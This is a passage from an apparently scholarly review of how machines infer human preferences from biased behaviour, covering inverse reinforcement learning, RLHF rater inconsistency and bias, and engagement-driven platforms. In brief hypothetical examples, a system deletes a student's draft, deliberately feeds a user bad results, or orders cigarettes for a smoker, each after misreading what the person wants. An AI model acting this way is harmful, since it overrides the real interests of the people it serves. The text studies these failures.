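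Naive and sophisticated planners differ only in how they predict a′. A naive planner uses a delay of d + 1, as if their later self would still measure delays from today. A sophisticated planner uses a delay of 0, as they actually will when they make that choice.

Suppose k = 1. A doughnut is worth 6 on arrival and −4 a step later, and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth nothing on arrival and 7 a step later. Someone starts three steps from the doughnut shop and five from the café, on a route that passes the shop. At the start they value the café at 1 and the doughnut at 0.7, but at the shop door they value the doughnut at 4 and the café at 1.75. A naive walker sets out for the café and ends up with a doughnut. A sophisticated walker foresees this and values the short route at only 0.7, so they take a seven-step detour to the café, which they value at 0.78.

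Evans and colleagues then did the reverse, inferring preferences from walks. One walker, Alice, takes the shortest route to the café but turns off into a doughnut shop on the way. A perfect planner who wanted a doughnut would have gone to a nearer branch of the same shop, and one who wanted the café would have kept walking. Under the model, Alice either chooses very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnut.

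Another walker, Beth, takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. She may be sophisticated, choosing this route because she expects the doughnuts to tempt her. But if the route passes a noodle shop that happens to be closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. The model keeps both explanations, and assigns noodles a high value only in combination with a belief that the shop is open.

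In one example, someone eats doughnuts on two of three trips and takes Beth's route to the café on the other. A model without time inconsistency infers that they prefer doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café, because temptation would explain all three walks if they did, while someone who preferred doughnuts would have little reason to make the detour.

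A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even, and it depends on the priors, rising if they give less weight to very random behaviour. The conclusion also depends on the researchers' decision to treat undiscounted utility as what the person wants and the extra pull of nearby rewards as a bias. Someone who considered this pull part of the person's preferences could accept the whole model and still recommend doughnuts.

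### How people explain the same walks

Evans and colleagues had no true preferences to check these inferences against, so they compared them with people's inferences. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the town and had gone straight to the café on two earlier trips, then rated four explanations of a new walk. They rated giving in to temptation highest as an explanation of Alice's walk, and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's.

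Another 71 people saw one of the walks without this background and wrote their own explanations. This time, people gave false beliefs and ordinary preferences as explanations more often than temptation. One person suggested that the walker hadn't known about the closer doughnut shop. The model's top three explanations were the same as people's. It also ranked temptation lower, because temptation produces these walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

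Fifty people saw the three trips, and 54% of their answers favoured the café. With a margin of error of 7 points, this is compatible with both the model's 0.59 and an even split. The answers do show that people don't simply assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one, or nearly everyone would have said doughnuts. But agreement between people and the model doesn't show that either is right, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

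### Learning the bias from data

Evans and colleagues wrote each bias into the planner by hand, which goes wrong if they omit a bias or choose the wrong one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student probably misjudged how long the work would take. A machine that modeled only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could repeat them.

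Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They had to add assumptions, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that every reward function fits a person's behavior if the planner can be anything. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This excludes planners that change arbitrarily from task to task, but not an anti-rational one. To exclude that too, they gave the machine the person's reward function for some of the tasks in one version, and assumed that the person was close to optimal in the other.

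They tested both versions on simulated people in small mazes, with a neural network as the planner. In the version with known rewards, the network learned from 7,000 policies and their reward functions, and the machine then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000 policies. In the near-optimal version, the network first learned to imitate a perfect planner, and the machine then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies. There were 12 kinds of people, including naive, sophisticated, short-sighted and overconfident ones, with and without random error. The score was the share of the possible reward that a perfect planner would earn for the person by pursuing the inferred reward function:

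| Planner | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Assumed to be perfect | 67% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned from a near-optimal starting point | 86% |
| Learned without that starting point | 3% |

Learning the planner helped most with people who both discounted hyperbolically and chose with random error. For the naive discounters, the score rose from 77% under the Boltzmann assumption to over 98% when the planner was learned with known rewards.

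The last row of the table shows the results without the near-optimal assumption. The network predicted behaviour better without it. When the person was a perfect planner, for example, it correctly predicted 72% of their moves in new mazes, compared with 64% with the assumption. But the rewards it inferred were almost worthless as a guide to what people wanted.

The neural network also lost accuracy because it planned only approximately. When the person was a perfect planner, an exact model of perfect planning scored 98%, while the learned planners scored about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss dwarfs the gain from learning the bias, but their results for other kinds of people are more favorable to learning. The same exact model scored only 9% for people who planned well but chose with Boltzmann noise, and it averaged 72% over all 12 kinds of people. An exact planner is therefore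 better if it roughly matches the person, but a learned planner is safer when nobody knows which exact planner would match.

### Training on behaviour with known rewards

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) dropped the planner and trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples with known reward functions. One part of the network summarises a set of observed behaviours, and another uses this summary to predict the reward in any given situation.

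In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a target. The network was given only gestures in which an arm reached towards the target without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards still moved the object 82% of the way to the target on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the gestures made no progress. On the mazes that Shah and colleagues had used, the network scored close to the maximum for every kind of simulated person.

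Schwarzer and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the method does as well as the observed behaviour allows. But if people with different preferences behave identically, the network predicts only their average reward. Suppose 70 out of every 100 people who take a doughnut value it at 1, and the other 30, who are trying to diet, value it at −2. The network will predict 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and a robot relying on that prediction will bring doughnuts to all of them. The guarantee also requires that new people behave like those in the training data. In practice, the method needs many labels. With 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled situations for each, the robot moved the object 78% of the way after watching an arm circle the wrong spot, compared with 2% when it had 80 tasks and 100 labels for each.

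The normative assumption is in the labels, since a label states what the person wanted. A simulator supplied them in these experiments, and Schwarzer and colleagues leave open how to get them for real people. There are a few possible sources:

- **Assigned goals.** Researchers can pay people to land a spacecraft in a game, and then they know the goal. But players may also care about finishing quickly, and their mistakes in a game may not resemble their mistakes at home. Shah and colleagues expect people to have different biases in different tasks.
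- **Agreed goals.** Nearly everyone who plays competitive chess wants to win. No such agreement exists about how much someone should save or eat.
- **Later reports.** A machine could ask people afterwards whether they were glad of a choice, or read their facial expressions. But the answer may depend on the timing. A smoker may regret a cigarette an hour after smoking it, and regret abstaining in the middle of a craving.
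- **Other people's judgements.** Friends, doctors or programmers could supply the labels, as they do when they decide which posts are clickbait. The machine would then learn their view of what the person wants.

Labels for people's preferences are therefore easiest to get where those preferences are least in doubt. Researchers can't, for example, assign a smoker the wish to quit and then record how the smoker fails to do it.

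### How long someone thinks before choosing

Errors caused by a problem's difficulty also require a different model from random errors. The Boltzmann model doesn't account for how hard the better option is to find. No single β fits a chess player who always takes a win one move away but misses most wins five moves away.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, replaced random error with a limit on computation. Their planner searches for a good action and can stop at any time, taking the best answer so far. The machine infers both the person's rewards and their *inference budget*, which is how long they search. This takes little computation, because a 20-step search also produces the answers for every smaller budget.

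Suppose someone walks to an orange star when the route is simple, but to a blue star when finding the orange one means solving a maze, even though the orange star is no further away. A machine that accounts for the maze's difficulty can infer that they prefer orange but couldn't find the route, and could then give them a hint. If it ignored the difficulty, it might conclude that they had come to like blue.

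In simulated mazes, the method predicted 44% of moves correctly, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly, so Jacob and colleagues attributed the remaining errors to the inferred rewards. This is a little worrying, because the rewards are what a machine most needs to infer correctly in order to help people.

The results for real people were much closer. In a game where players described colours to each other, both models identified the intended colour about 84% of the time. In chess, the method predicted 44.2% of moves, while an established method that models differences between players differently predicted 43.8%. But the inferred budgets made sense, because they were larger for stronger players and for games with more time per move.

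The chess experiment assumed that every player wanted to win, so it tested whether the method could measure thinking, not whether it could discover preferences. More generally, the method assumes that people want whatever they would have chosen after a longer search. This assumption fits a chess player who overlooks a winning move, but it doesn't fit the smoker.

People discount the future, run out of time and make random mistakes, all at once. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) combines discounting, short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat earlier actions and random lapses in one decision model, and fits it to language models playing three games about shared resources. Language models are convenient subjects because researchers can tell them what to care about. Abels and colleagues gave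 them 24 different sets of priorities, and the inferred preferences broadly matched these, with some divergences. The decision model, when fitted to one game, also helped to predict choices in the others, which preferences measured by standard tests did not do consistently. This suggests that the joint method can find patterns that are stable across games, but language models may not make the same mistakes as people.

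### Separating beliefs from preferences

Beliefs are hard to separate from preferences because a strong belief can have the same effect as a strong preference. Suppose carrying an umbrella lowers a person's utility by 2. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of rain and would lose 10 units of utility by getting soaked is indifferent about taking it. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance and would lose 5 units is also indifferent.

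Economists have worked on this problem for decades, mostly separately from researchers on inverse reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields. One solution is to assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match how often things really happen. The researcher can then take the chance of rain from weather records and infer how much people dislike getting wet. The opposite solution is to assume the reward and infer the beliefs. This suits professional tennis players, who presumably serve to win the point.

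A third solution uses something that changes beliefs but not preferences. If a forecast convinces both people that the chance of rain is 50%, taking the umbrella gains the first person 3 and the second only 0.5. The first will take it more reliably, so a machine can tell the two apart. Economists call the assumption that the forecast changes only beliefs an *exclusion restriction*. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) describes earlier work that used such restrictions to recover preferences together with possibly mistaken beliefs.

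Each solution explains odd choices differently. If the researcher assumes rational expectations, Beth cannot have believed that a closed noodle shop was open, so the model must explain her walk by her tastes or by noise. If the researcher instead fixes the reward, every odd choice counts as a false belief or a failure of planning.

For many purposes this doesn't matter much. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%, without having to diagnose each driver's biases. Drivers on familiar roads probably know roughly what to expect, and a poor recommendation delays them by a few minutes.

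Beliefs cause more trouble when a person's bias affects how they learn. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, modelled people who try options repeatedly and learn from the results. Suppose a café serves someone a good meal on half of their visits, but they perceive half of the bad meals as good. The café then seems good to them 75% of the time. They go back exactly as often as an unbiased person with the same initial beliefs whose café really is good 75% of the time. A machine that observes only where people eat cannot tell the two apart.

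Confirmation bias is different, because people discount bad news more heavily the more confident they already are. Biechy and colleagues prove that a machine can detect it by giving someone who is already confident in an option a long enough run of failures. An unbiased person would give up on the option, while a biased one would explain the failures away and carry on. But the machine would be deliberately giving bad results to someone it was supposed to help. The test also assumes that the diner cares about how good the meals actually are. If the diner cares about how good they seem, perceiving a meal as better than it was may not be a mistake.

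### Learning when everyone makes mistakes

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes only a limit on the size of people's errors, whereas the methods above try to describe the errors themselves. For each person, the machine starts with an upper bound, ε, on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible. It rejects every reward function under which anyone's shortfall would exceed their ε, and keeps the rest.

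This lets a machine learn from people who are all far from optimal, provided they know different things. In one experiment, simulated people crossed a grid with 20 shortcuts, and each person knew only one of them. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred reward function, so lower was better. As the number of people rose from one to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. A standard method based on Boltzmann-like choice barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it gave high rewards to whatever people did most often.

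Here the normative assumption is ε. If ε is 0 for the smoker, smoking must be at least as good for them as abstaining, and if ε is large enough, their smoking doesn't rule out any preference. Kim and colleagues suggest that when nobody knows ε, researchers should start with a loose limit and tighten it while checking the machine's performance. But to check whether it serves real people well, they would again need to know what those people want. The method also assumes that everyone shares one reward function. People who have quit smoking can reveal what a current smoker wants only if they all want the same thing.

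### Stating a rule or showing choices

People who use an AI agent can also describe their preferences in words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether this works better than showing the agent the user's choices. They had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Afterwards the participants made 13 similar choices themselves. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's first 13 choices, and another received only the written instructions.

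The agent given the choices matched 74% of the person's later decisions, the agent given the instructions matched 71%, and an agent with no information about the person matched 65%. Two well-chosen examples worked as well as the written instructions. The results were similar with GPT-5.4.

The problem seems to have been the instructions people wrote. When Claude wrote the instructions based on a person's choices, an agent that followed them matched 73% of the person's choices. The gap was also larger for people who departed more often from expected utility theory. For example, someone might prefer a guaranteed smaller prize to an 80% chance of a bigger one, yet prefer a 20% chance of the bigger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. Expected utility theory rules this out because the second choice only divides both probabilities in the first by four. The gap was not significant among people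 who showed no such pattern, perhaps because their preferences were simpler to put into words.

People also did not know which method suited them. Choices worked better for 46% of people, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When people had to pick one of the two agents, 56% of those without a tie picked the better one, which is not significantly better than guessing.

An average difference of three percentage points is small, and Ellis and Huang's measure of success favours choices. They counted an agent as right if it matched what the person later chose, which assumes that the later choices were not mistakes. This is reasonable for lotteries, where people may differ in how much risk they like. But by the same measure, an agent that had watched the smoker for a few mornings would do very well by ordering cigarettes, while one that followed the instruction "help me quit" would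 nearly always be marked wrong. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when people's statements and choices differ, for example because they overvalue the present, it may be unclear which an agent should match.

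## Unreliable human judgements in language model training

An AI agent that learns from one user's choices at least serves that same user. Developers of general-purpose assistants usually train a model on the pooled judgements of many paid raters instead, then offer it to millions of other people. If the raters share a bias, or have no real opinion about what they are rating, the effects can reach every user.

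### The choice model behind RLHF

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and usually then to imitate good example answers. RLHF follows, in three steps:

1. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. (In some datasets they score each answer instead.)
2. Developers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a number, so that the numbers predict the raters' choices.
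3. They train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from how it answered before.

Step 2 relies on the Boltzmann model. With only two options, it becomes

P(rater chooses A over B) = logistic(β × [r(A) − r(B)])

where r is the reward and logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Developers usually use one β for every rater and every question. If raters choose A 75% of the time and β = 1, the reward model learns that A is ln 3 ≈ 1.1 better than B.

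This treats the raters as if they all shared one stable ranking, with A above B, and sometimes made mistakes. But the same 75% could have other causes, and the reward model would learn the same reward difference of 1.1 in each case. Perhaps three quarters of the raters firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, in which case different users should probably get different answers. Or perhaps half of them prefer A and the other half have no opinion and pick at random, in which case half of the labels carry no information about what raters prefer.

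### From no opinion to a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should check whether raters' responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They describe a range of responses, with *non-attitudes* at one end, which are answers people give to questions on which they have no opinion. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Constructed preferences, in the middle, are ones people form when asked. Settled preferences, at the other end, stay much the same over time and under different wordings, and predict what people do.

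Some disagreement has nothing to do with this range. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. Each could answer consistently, so asking them again would not reveal the misunderstanding.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the consistency of real judgements by comparing the scores that the same rater gave to similar items on a 100-point scale. They counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. They started with PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people rated chatbots' answers. In 136 of 683 pairs with nearly identical prompts (20%), the rater's two scores were at least 15 points apart.

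However, only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical answers, so in the rest the rater may simply have liked one answer more. The same doubt applies to the finding that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. An appendix reports almost the same rate whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical, which suggests that something other than the prompts, perhaps differences between the answers, explains much of the inconsistency.

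The best evidence comes from 44 pairs of ratings with the same prompt, answer and model, in which the scores differed by 35 points on average. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

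Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes such as not reading the answer, and one as a real but unsettled view. The classification depended on whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. They also chose only cases where the scores differed, so the proportions don't show how often raters in general have no opinion.

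### Whether "similar" prompts are equivalent

The second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful each of 150 prompts was. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's scores within seven pairs of similar prompts. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons (36%).

That figure overstates the problem, because Ghafouri and colleagues thought one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs. For example, one prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. It was sensible for a rater to give the second a higher score.

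They judged the other three pairs to be equivalent, but the scores within these pairs still differed by more than 30 points in 17% of comparisons. In one pair, both prompts asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits. The first mentioned overriding "boron control systems" and ignoring alarms, and the second mentioned manipulating "boron levels" and suppressing automatic shutdown. The first prompt scored 80 on average and the second 65. One rater gave the first 100 and the second 0, and the 0 is hard to justify.

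The case is less clear for a pair of prompts about software security. One asked how a researcher would look for an app's weaknesses "without exploiting them". The other asked for detailed steps, from someone who said they were studying penetration testing. A rater could reasonably find the second prompt riskier because it asked for detailed steps, or less risky because it came from a student. As with framing effects, people may be responding to information that the wording carries. The two prompts' average scores were almost identical, at 48 and 49, but 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Raters reacted to the wording in both directions, so their reactions largely cancelled out, unlike their reactions to the reactor prompts.

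### How much inconsistent raters change the result

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by 13.2 points. Their detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half that.

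They simulated verdicts from panels of five raters. Drawing panels only from the consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Drawing them only from the inconsistent half flipped it on 11 prompts. The headline figure seems to be the sum of the two. Verdicts also flip more easily in this dataset than they would in most others, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts.

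A more serious difficulty is that filtering out "inconsistent" raters might discard some of the most careful ones. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much a rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. Suppose five prompts about privacy range from harmless to dangerous. One rater scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another gives all five a 90. If the two raters' scores vary equally across random sets of prompts, the first rater counts as less consistent, even though they may be drawing finer distinctions. This could also help to explain why the "consistent" raters found the prompts more harmful on average, since someone who gives every prompt on a worrying theme a very high score will show little variation within that theme.

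Filtering could also remove legitimate differences of opinion. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. But such traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter wouldn't obviously remove one group's opinions.

Repeating an identical item avoids the question of whether two items are equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add about $250 to a $5,000 rating job. They leave open whether using these checks to filter or reweight raters would produce a better reward model.

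### Giving suspect judgements less weight

A rater can also be perfectly consistent and still biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* addresses this by giving each judgement its own β. A separate language model acts as a judge and estimates D, the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice that the judge strongly suspects (D = 0.9) gets β = 0.02, and one that it hardly suspects (D = 0.1) gets β = 0.98.

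Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the unbiased answer. With β = 1 for everyone, the reward model scores the biased answer higher by ln 3 ≈ 1.1. If the three biased choices have β = 0.02 and the unbiased one has β = 0.98, the best fit scores the unbiased answer higher by about 3.5. A choice with β near zero is almost uninformative, so ranking the answers against it barely increases the reward model's training loss.

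The method therefore discounts biased choices but does not correct them, so it can't help with a bias that affects every rater. If all four raters had chosen the biased answer, that answer would still have come out ahead, because a low β weakens the evidence without reversing it.

The researchers tested it on two sets of questions designed to expose biases. The smaller, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, and the larger, CogBias, has about 29,000 test cases on 29 biases. One of the biases in BRU is the conjunction fallacy, best known from the case of Linda, a former philosophy student with a strong concern for social justice. Most people say Linda is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

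No human raters took part. The researchers turned each question into a choice between a biased and an unbiased answer, and generated labels that usually favoured the biased one. The table shows how often a small language model, Mistral 7B, gave the unbiased answer on new CogBias questions after training:

| Biased labels for each unbiased label | β = 1 for every label | β adjusted for suspected bias |
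| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48% | 83% |
| 3 | 2% | 68% |
| 5 | 2% | 54% |

The model gave the unbiased answer 42% of the time before this training. With three biased labels for each unbiased one, fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than a β of 1, because changing a single β can't reverse a ranking. On BRU, the adjusted model scored 49% and the fixed-β models about 10%. However, the test had only 21 questions, and the adjusted model's improvement over the model before training was not statistically significant.

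The gains depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. On CogBias, the researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores where they were systematically wrong. That would be harder with real ratings, since nobody records which bias each comparison might involve.

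### Who decides what counts as a bias

In these experiments, BRU came with an answer key, and for CogBias the researchers treated as correct the option that scored as least biased on the dataset's own metric. They then chose k and θ to separate the "correct" labels from the biased ones. Everyday use would have no answer key, so the judge model would decide case by case, and the raters might never learn that their choices had been given almost no weight.

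The paper acknowledges a risk of paternalism but argues that the method reinterprets people's choices only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence in Linda's case, where the error is logical and most people would probably want it corrected. It is weaker for loss aversion, another of the CogBias biases, which may not be a mistake. If a rater prefers an answer that advises a user against a risky bet, the judge might attribute the choice to loss aversion and discount it, even if the rater had weighed the possible loss correctly.

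The method also assumes that people have true preferences which bias obscures. This assumption fits the evidence problem, but not a rater who had no view about Kanye West before being asked. A developer could avoid some of these difficulties by explaining the suspected bias to the rater and asking again, much as Lichtenstein did with her students, though some raters might still refuse to change their answers.

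### Raters' working conditions

The state raters are in while they work may also bias their judgements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer answers offering immediate and unconditional emotional support. Unlike sycophancy, this preference would not depend on whether an answer agreed with the user's beliefs.

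If a fraction f of judgements come from stressed raters, and stress raises the probability of choosing the more comforting answer by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47% in favour of the comforting answer, which gains about 0.12 in the reward model. Adding more raters would not remove this shift, because it is always in the same direction.

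The third step of RLHF can enlarge this small advantage. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(reward difference/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With λ = 0.1, an extra 0.12 of reward makes the odds of the comforting answer over the other about 3.3 times what they would have been without the stressed raters. All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured f or δ.

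Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit in which developers or outsiders would give a model 200 prompts, some about grief, abuse or loneliness, some neutral, and some on the border between emotional support and safety refusal. The auditors would then measure features such as how early the model offers comfort and how soon it moves on to practical advice. If stressed raters had influenced the model, the comforting style should be strongest on the distressing prompts, whereas ordinary training for a friendly tone should make the model warmer on all prompts.

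The audit has apparently not been run. The paper plans a pilot on three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, and reports no results. A positive result could not establish the cause, because developers might have chosen the comforting style on purpose, or it could have come from GPT-4o, which also supplied preference ratings for this model. To test the hypothesis itself, researchers would need raters' work records or an experiment comparing the same kind of ratings under calm and stressful conditions. The evidence that such work is stressful comes mostly from content moderators, who see violent and abusive material all day, and much less comes from people who compare chatbots' answers.

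### Whether trained models show human biases

If biased ratings strongly shaped language models, the models should show human biases. The evidence on whether they do varies by task. Questions about beliefs, such as how likely an event is, usually have a correct answer, while questions about preferences, such as which gamble to take, may not.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put ten belief questions and six preference questions from classic experiments to 12 models, 100 times each. The table counts the questions on which most of a model's answers were of the given kind:

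| Model | Human-like on preferences (out of 6) | Rational on beliefs (out of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Larger and newer models tended to be more human-like on preferences and more rational on beliefs. Bini and colleagues conjecture that RLHF contributed to the first trend and more data and computing power to the second, but they did not test either explanation. "Rational" here means following expected utility theory, so some of the human-like answers may not be mistakes.

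These models are now old, and newer ones fit the pattern less well. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, nine recent models gave losses between 0.88 and 1.59 times as much weight as gains, all below Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for people. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that the latest commercial models no longer made the bias-related errors that earlier models had made on classic cognitive tests, but these tests are famous and the models may have learned the answers.

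In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 30 management scenarios taken from the same source as CogBias. Each scenario had a neutral version and a version designed to trigger one of six biases. Only *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate, shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's. For framing, loss aversion and two other biases, all seven models shifted in the opposite direction. With five scenarios per bias, however, only the reversal for framing was statistically reliable. These results are nearly the reverse of what Bini and colleagues found in older models, since anchoring affects beliefs, while framing and loss aversion affect choices.

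A reversed bias is still a fault, because the model's answer depends on something that should not affect it. The models may have recognised the textbook set-up and overcorrected. Letting them reason for longer did not reliably reduce these biases. Telling them to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring in all five scenarios, but with so few scenarios the result fell just short of statistical significance.

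A model that shares a human bias may not have learned it from raters. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 summaries of research that described loss aversion as a bias, and then offered them gambles. The models showed more loss aversion when the research reported more of it. The prompt told them to answer using only the information provided, so they may partly have been following instructions. But pretraining also exposes language models to a great deal of text about human biases before any rater sees their answers. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that pretraining shaped a model's biases more than later training on instructions did. Better ratings could therefore stop RLHF from adding new biases but leave many of those from pretraining in place.

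## Preferences that conflict over time and that an AI can change

Even a careful, unbiased rating records only what someone thinks when they give it. They may think differently an hour later, like a smoker who wants to quit when he has breakfast but wants a cigarette by eleven o'clock. A system that learns from people's immediate reactions will serve the preferences they have at that moment. If it interacts with them for long enough, it may also change what they want.

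### An impulsive system and a deliberate one

A party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps, and the host refills it. The guest may be grateful, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. Online platforms are in the host's position, because they can see what users watch but not whether users are glad they watched it. When people stop using social media for an experiment, they don't seem less happy, and some seem happier.

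*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform's user as two systems. The impulsive system reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the deliberate system decides whether to stay. The deliberate system also decides whether to visit the platform at all, allowing for the time that the impulsive system will waste.

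Three numbers describe the platform's content:

- **Value (v)** is what the deliberate system gains from an item, on average, while it still wants more.
- **Span (q)** is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate system still wants more.
- **Moreishness (p)** is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive system.

Each item also costs the user W, the value of whatever else they could have done with the time. A visit has two phases. In the first, the user wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second, the user has had enough but stays until an item fails to hook them. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. Therefore

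expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not moreish | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Not moreish, longer span | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Fairly moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
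| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as users will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the second row from the last. Visits in both are twice as long as in the first row, but the benefit has doubled in the second row and disappeared in the last. If the platform makes its content any more moreish than in the last row, the user stops visiting. Engagement would therefore rise steadily and then suddenly drop to zero, as when a heavy user deletes their account.

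### When more engagement means less benefit

Moreish content isn't always bad for users, because content that grabs people's attention may also be better. Suppose that each increase of 0.1 in p also adds 0.08 to the value of an item. Starting from the first row of the table, the benefit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero at a p of about 0.9. Session length increases throughout, so raising p to increase engagement also benefits users until p reaches 0.5.

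Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value. The second case doesn't depend on impulsiveness. For example, a series of instructional videos may keep someone watching when one short video would have answered their question. With v = 1.3, q = 0.9 and p = 0, the user watches ten items for a benefit of 3, whereas the content in the first row gives a benefit of 5 from five items. Maximising engagement is nearly optimal for users if none of the content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value.

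The effect of a design change also depends on the content. In the model, a reminder to take a break is an item that has no value, hooks nobody and leaves the user wanting as much as before. If the very moreish platform replaces one item in ten with a break, the average visit shrinks from 9 items to 8.1, and the benefit rises from 1 to 1.9. On the platform in the first row, the same breaks reduce the benefit from 5 to 4.4. Autoplay makes content more moreish because it removes a moment when the deliberate system might regain control. Showing more suggested videos gives people better options but also more chances to be hooked, so a platform that maximises engagement will usually show too many.

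A platform could find out how moreish its content is by asking users how long they had meant to stay. Users of the very moreish platform would say they had meant to stay for five items, although they stayed for nine. The platform could also check whether people who stay longer report being more satisfied, or whether visits are getting longer while fewer people visit.

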